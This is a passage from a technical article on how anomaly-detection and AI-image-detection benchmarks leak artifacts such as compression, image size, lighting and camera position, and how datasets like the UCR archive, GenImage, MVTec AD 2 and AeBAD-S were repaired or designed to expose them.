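Their replacement, the UCR Time Series Anomaly Archive, has exactly one anomaly in each test series, which a detector must locate. Some of the anomalies are natural, and a second recording confirms them. For example, an electrocardiogram showed which beat in a blood-pressure signal was abnormal. Wu and Keogh made others by inserting an anomaly at a random location, which removes the advantage of guessing that the anomaly is near the end. If a series has 10,000 points and any answer within 100 points counts as correct,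 always choosing the same point succeeds about 2% of the time.

One of the constructed series also illustrates coverage. It records the steps of a person with an uneven gait, and Wu and Keogh replaced one right-foot step with a left-foot step. The person slowed down to turn around at the end of the measuring plate. Wu and Keogh included such turns in both the training and test parts, so a detector should not flag them. The splice could still leave a seam, as a pasted patch does in an image.

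They report no comparable figure for one-line rules on the new archive, but say that such rules may solve a small fraction of it. Including exactly one anomaly in each series also gives the detector information, because it never has to decide whether an anomaly is present. *PaAno* (2026) lists single anomalies and anomalies placed at the end of the series among the unrealistic assumptions of time-series benchmarks. It uses TSB-AD, a newer benchmark that corrects labelling errors and makes more realistic assumptions.

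### Compression that differs between classes

The most detailed dataset repair is for supervised classifiers that distinguish photographs from AI-generated pictures. In GenImage, a large dataset for this task, the photographs are JPEG files and the generated pictures are uncompressed PNG files. A factory would create the same mismatch if it archived images of good products as JPEGs but kept raw files of rejects in case of a complaint.

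*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) tested a GenImage-trained classifier on uncompressed photographs of faces. The classifier recognised 80.5% of them as real, 94.8% after they were saved as JPEGs at quality 95, and all of them at quality 60. This is a clean swap test because the photographs contained no generator traces that compression could have destroyed.

To balance the training set, Grommelt and colleagues kept only photographs with JPEG quality 96, the most common value, and saved the generated pictures at the same quality, so that every image had been compressed once. Compressing the whole dataset would have worked less well, because the photographs would have been compressed twice and the generated pictures once, so the two groups would still have differed. Random compression during training has the same drawback.

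These are the average accuracies on compressed test images, where guessing would give about 50%:

| JPEG quality of test images | Original training set | Balanced training set |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 53.9 | 67.2 |
| 80 | 50.6 | 59.4 |
| 60 | 50.6 | 55.1 |

The new training data made the classifiers less sensitive to compression, which cleaning the test data alone could not have done. Accuracy still fell as compression increased. The classifiers may still have relied partly on compression, or heavy compression may have erased the traces they were supposed to find.

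Image size was a second artifact, because each generator produces pictures of a fixed size while photographs vary. Grommelt and colleagues could see its effect only in the classifiers trained with balanced compression, since the original ones recognised photographs of every size almost perfectly from compression alone. After balancing, classifiers tended to do worse on photographs close in size to the generated pictures in their training set. The experiment cannot show whether this reliance on size was there all along, hidden by compression, or grew when compression stopped being useful.

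They then also matched picture size and the number of pictures of each subject. Average accuracy across generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one type of network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another. For these tests they saved the uncompressed test pictures at quality 96, so the test files changed along with the training set. Accuracy fell by about 7 points for a classifier trained on Stable Diffusion pictures and tested on those from Wukong, a generator with the same picture size, so the earlier result had probably depended partly on size.

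Matching compression and size left other differences between the real and generated images. Stable Diffusion was trained on a different photo collection than the one in GenImage, so its pictures may differ from the photographs in style. Some generators also add a hidden watermark. To match content more closely, *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) generates variants of real photographs that show nearly the same thing as the originals.

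When rebuilding a dataset is impractical, reporting results separately for each subset can still expose a mismatch. The detector in *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) models only real images, which makes it closer to an anomaly detector. The paper reports separate results for datasets with compressed and uncompressed photographs. In the uncompressed group, the generated images are also uncompressed, so the detector cannot use file format to tell real images from generated ones.

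### Benchmarks that vary the conditions on purpose

The survey *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Localization in Industrial Images* (2022) lists the small variation in lighting in the original MVTec AD as a weakness. Constant lighting carries no information about defects, but tests under it cannot show whether a detector depends on that lighting.

Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) varied the lighting in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, which has more than 8,000 images of eight kinds of product. Each product appears under at least four lighting conditions, which *SuperAD* (2025) lists as regular light, underexposure, overexposure and additional light sources. MVTec, which publishes the dataset, provides defect-free images for training and validation, and a public test set that covers every lighting condition and includes outlines of the defects. The private set and the private mixed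 set show the same scenes, the first under regular lighting and the second under varied lighting. MVTec keeps the defect outlines for both on its own server and returns only the results, so nobody can tune a detector to the outlines.

Good and defective products both appear under varied lighting, so the lighting alone should not reveal which products are defective. The mixed set deliberately includes lighting that is missing from the training images, which makes it useful for testing robustness. A training set for a real factory should instead include images taken under every lamp the factory uses.

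The repeated scenes show how much of a poor result comes from lighting. On a measure of how well the anomaly map covers each defect, the detector in *Reproducing INP-Former*, with its usual six prototypes, scored 34.5% on the private set, which has regular lighting, and 28.5% on the mixed set. Its score was already low under regular lighting, so the change in lighting accounts for only a small part of the difficulty.

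AeBAD-S, the set of engine blade images from *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift*, changes one condition at a time. It has 521 training images, all of good blades, and four groups of test images:

| Test group | Change from the training images | Good | Defective | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | None | 230 | 459 | 67% |
| Background | Different background | 93 | 212 | 70% |
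| Illumination | Different lighting | 75 | 198 | 73% |
| View | Camera positions mirrored | 92 | 280 | 75% |

The separate groups help locate a weakness. PatchCore's AUROC was 75.2% under unchanged conditions and 74.6% under new lighting but only 60.1% from new camera positions. No group combines a new background with new lighting, so the design cannot test whether the two together do more harm than each alone. The groups also differ in size, so the images cannot all be matched pairs.

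Defects are more common in the groups with changed conditions, so a rule that flagged every image with a changed condition would have an AUROC of about 0.53 on the pooled test images. The published results avoid this by averaging the AUROCs computed within each group. These AUROCs can miss false alarms, which a tester could measure by setting the threshold on good blades from the first group and applying it to good blades from the other three.

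### Too few defects and too many artifacts

The main obstacle to a crossed plan is that defects are rare. Suppose one bottle in 1,000 is defective and the operator wants ten defective images for each of the four combinations of camera and lamp. If each defective bottle is photographed once, the operator needs 40 defective bottles, and so about 40,000 bottles from the production line. Photographing each defective bottle under all four combinations reduces this to about 10,000, but the 40 images then show only ten different defects.

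Röchner and colleagues warn that random subsets of such small collections can miss whole types of anomaly. They recommend repeated resampling and confidence intervals. They also note that reliable evaluation with few anomalies remains an open problem.

Damaging good products is a quicker way to get balanced data. Yang, Xing and colleagues write in *3CAD* that most of the defects in MVTec AD and two other large benchmarks were made this way. The operator can even photograph the same bottle before and after damaging it. But artificial scratches may not resemble those from the production line, and handling can leave fingerprints only on the damaged bottles. Handling some bottles in the same way without damaging them would provide a control.

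Yang and colleagues used good and defective parts that staff collected from real production lines and photographed with the same equipment. Several years of projects yielded 11,462 images with defects, and few factories have an archive of that size. Matching existing images instead can mean discarding most of them, as when Grommelt and colleagues cut their training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000.

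Every further artifact with two settings doubles the number of combinations. Ten such artifacts give 1,024 combinations, or 2,048 groups once defect status is included. Röchner and colleagues propose defining benchmarks for groups of applications with the same requirements, which would narrow the task. They list robustness among these requirements but do not discuss cameras or lamps. A benchmark for bottle inspection could state which lamps and cameras vary and leave out conditions that never occur there. Having many small benchmarks may make detectors harder to compare. Röchner and colleagues accept that risk because an average over very different tasks can hide the differences that matter to a particular user. For example, averaging AeBAD-S with the original MVTec AD would hide most of PatchCore's difficulty with new camera positions.

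Dataset builders can deliberately cross an artifact with the defect labels only if they have noticed it. Photographing the products in random order helps with unnoticed artifacts, because a flicker in a lamp, for example, will then affect good and defective products about equally if there are enough of both. But randomizing the order cannot balance differences that arose before photography. If rejected bottles spend a week in a dusty bin before anyone photographs them, dust will appear with the defects whichever camera and lamp are used.
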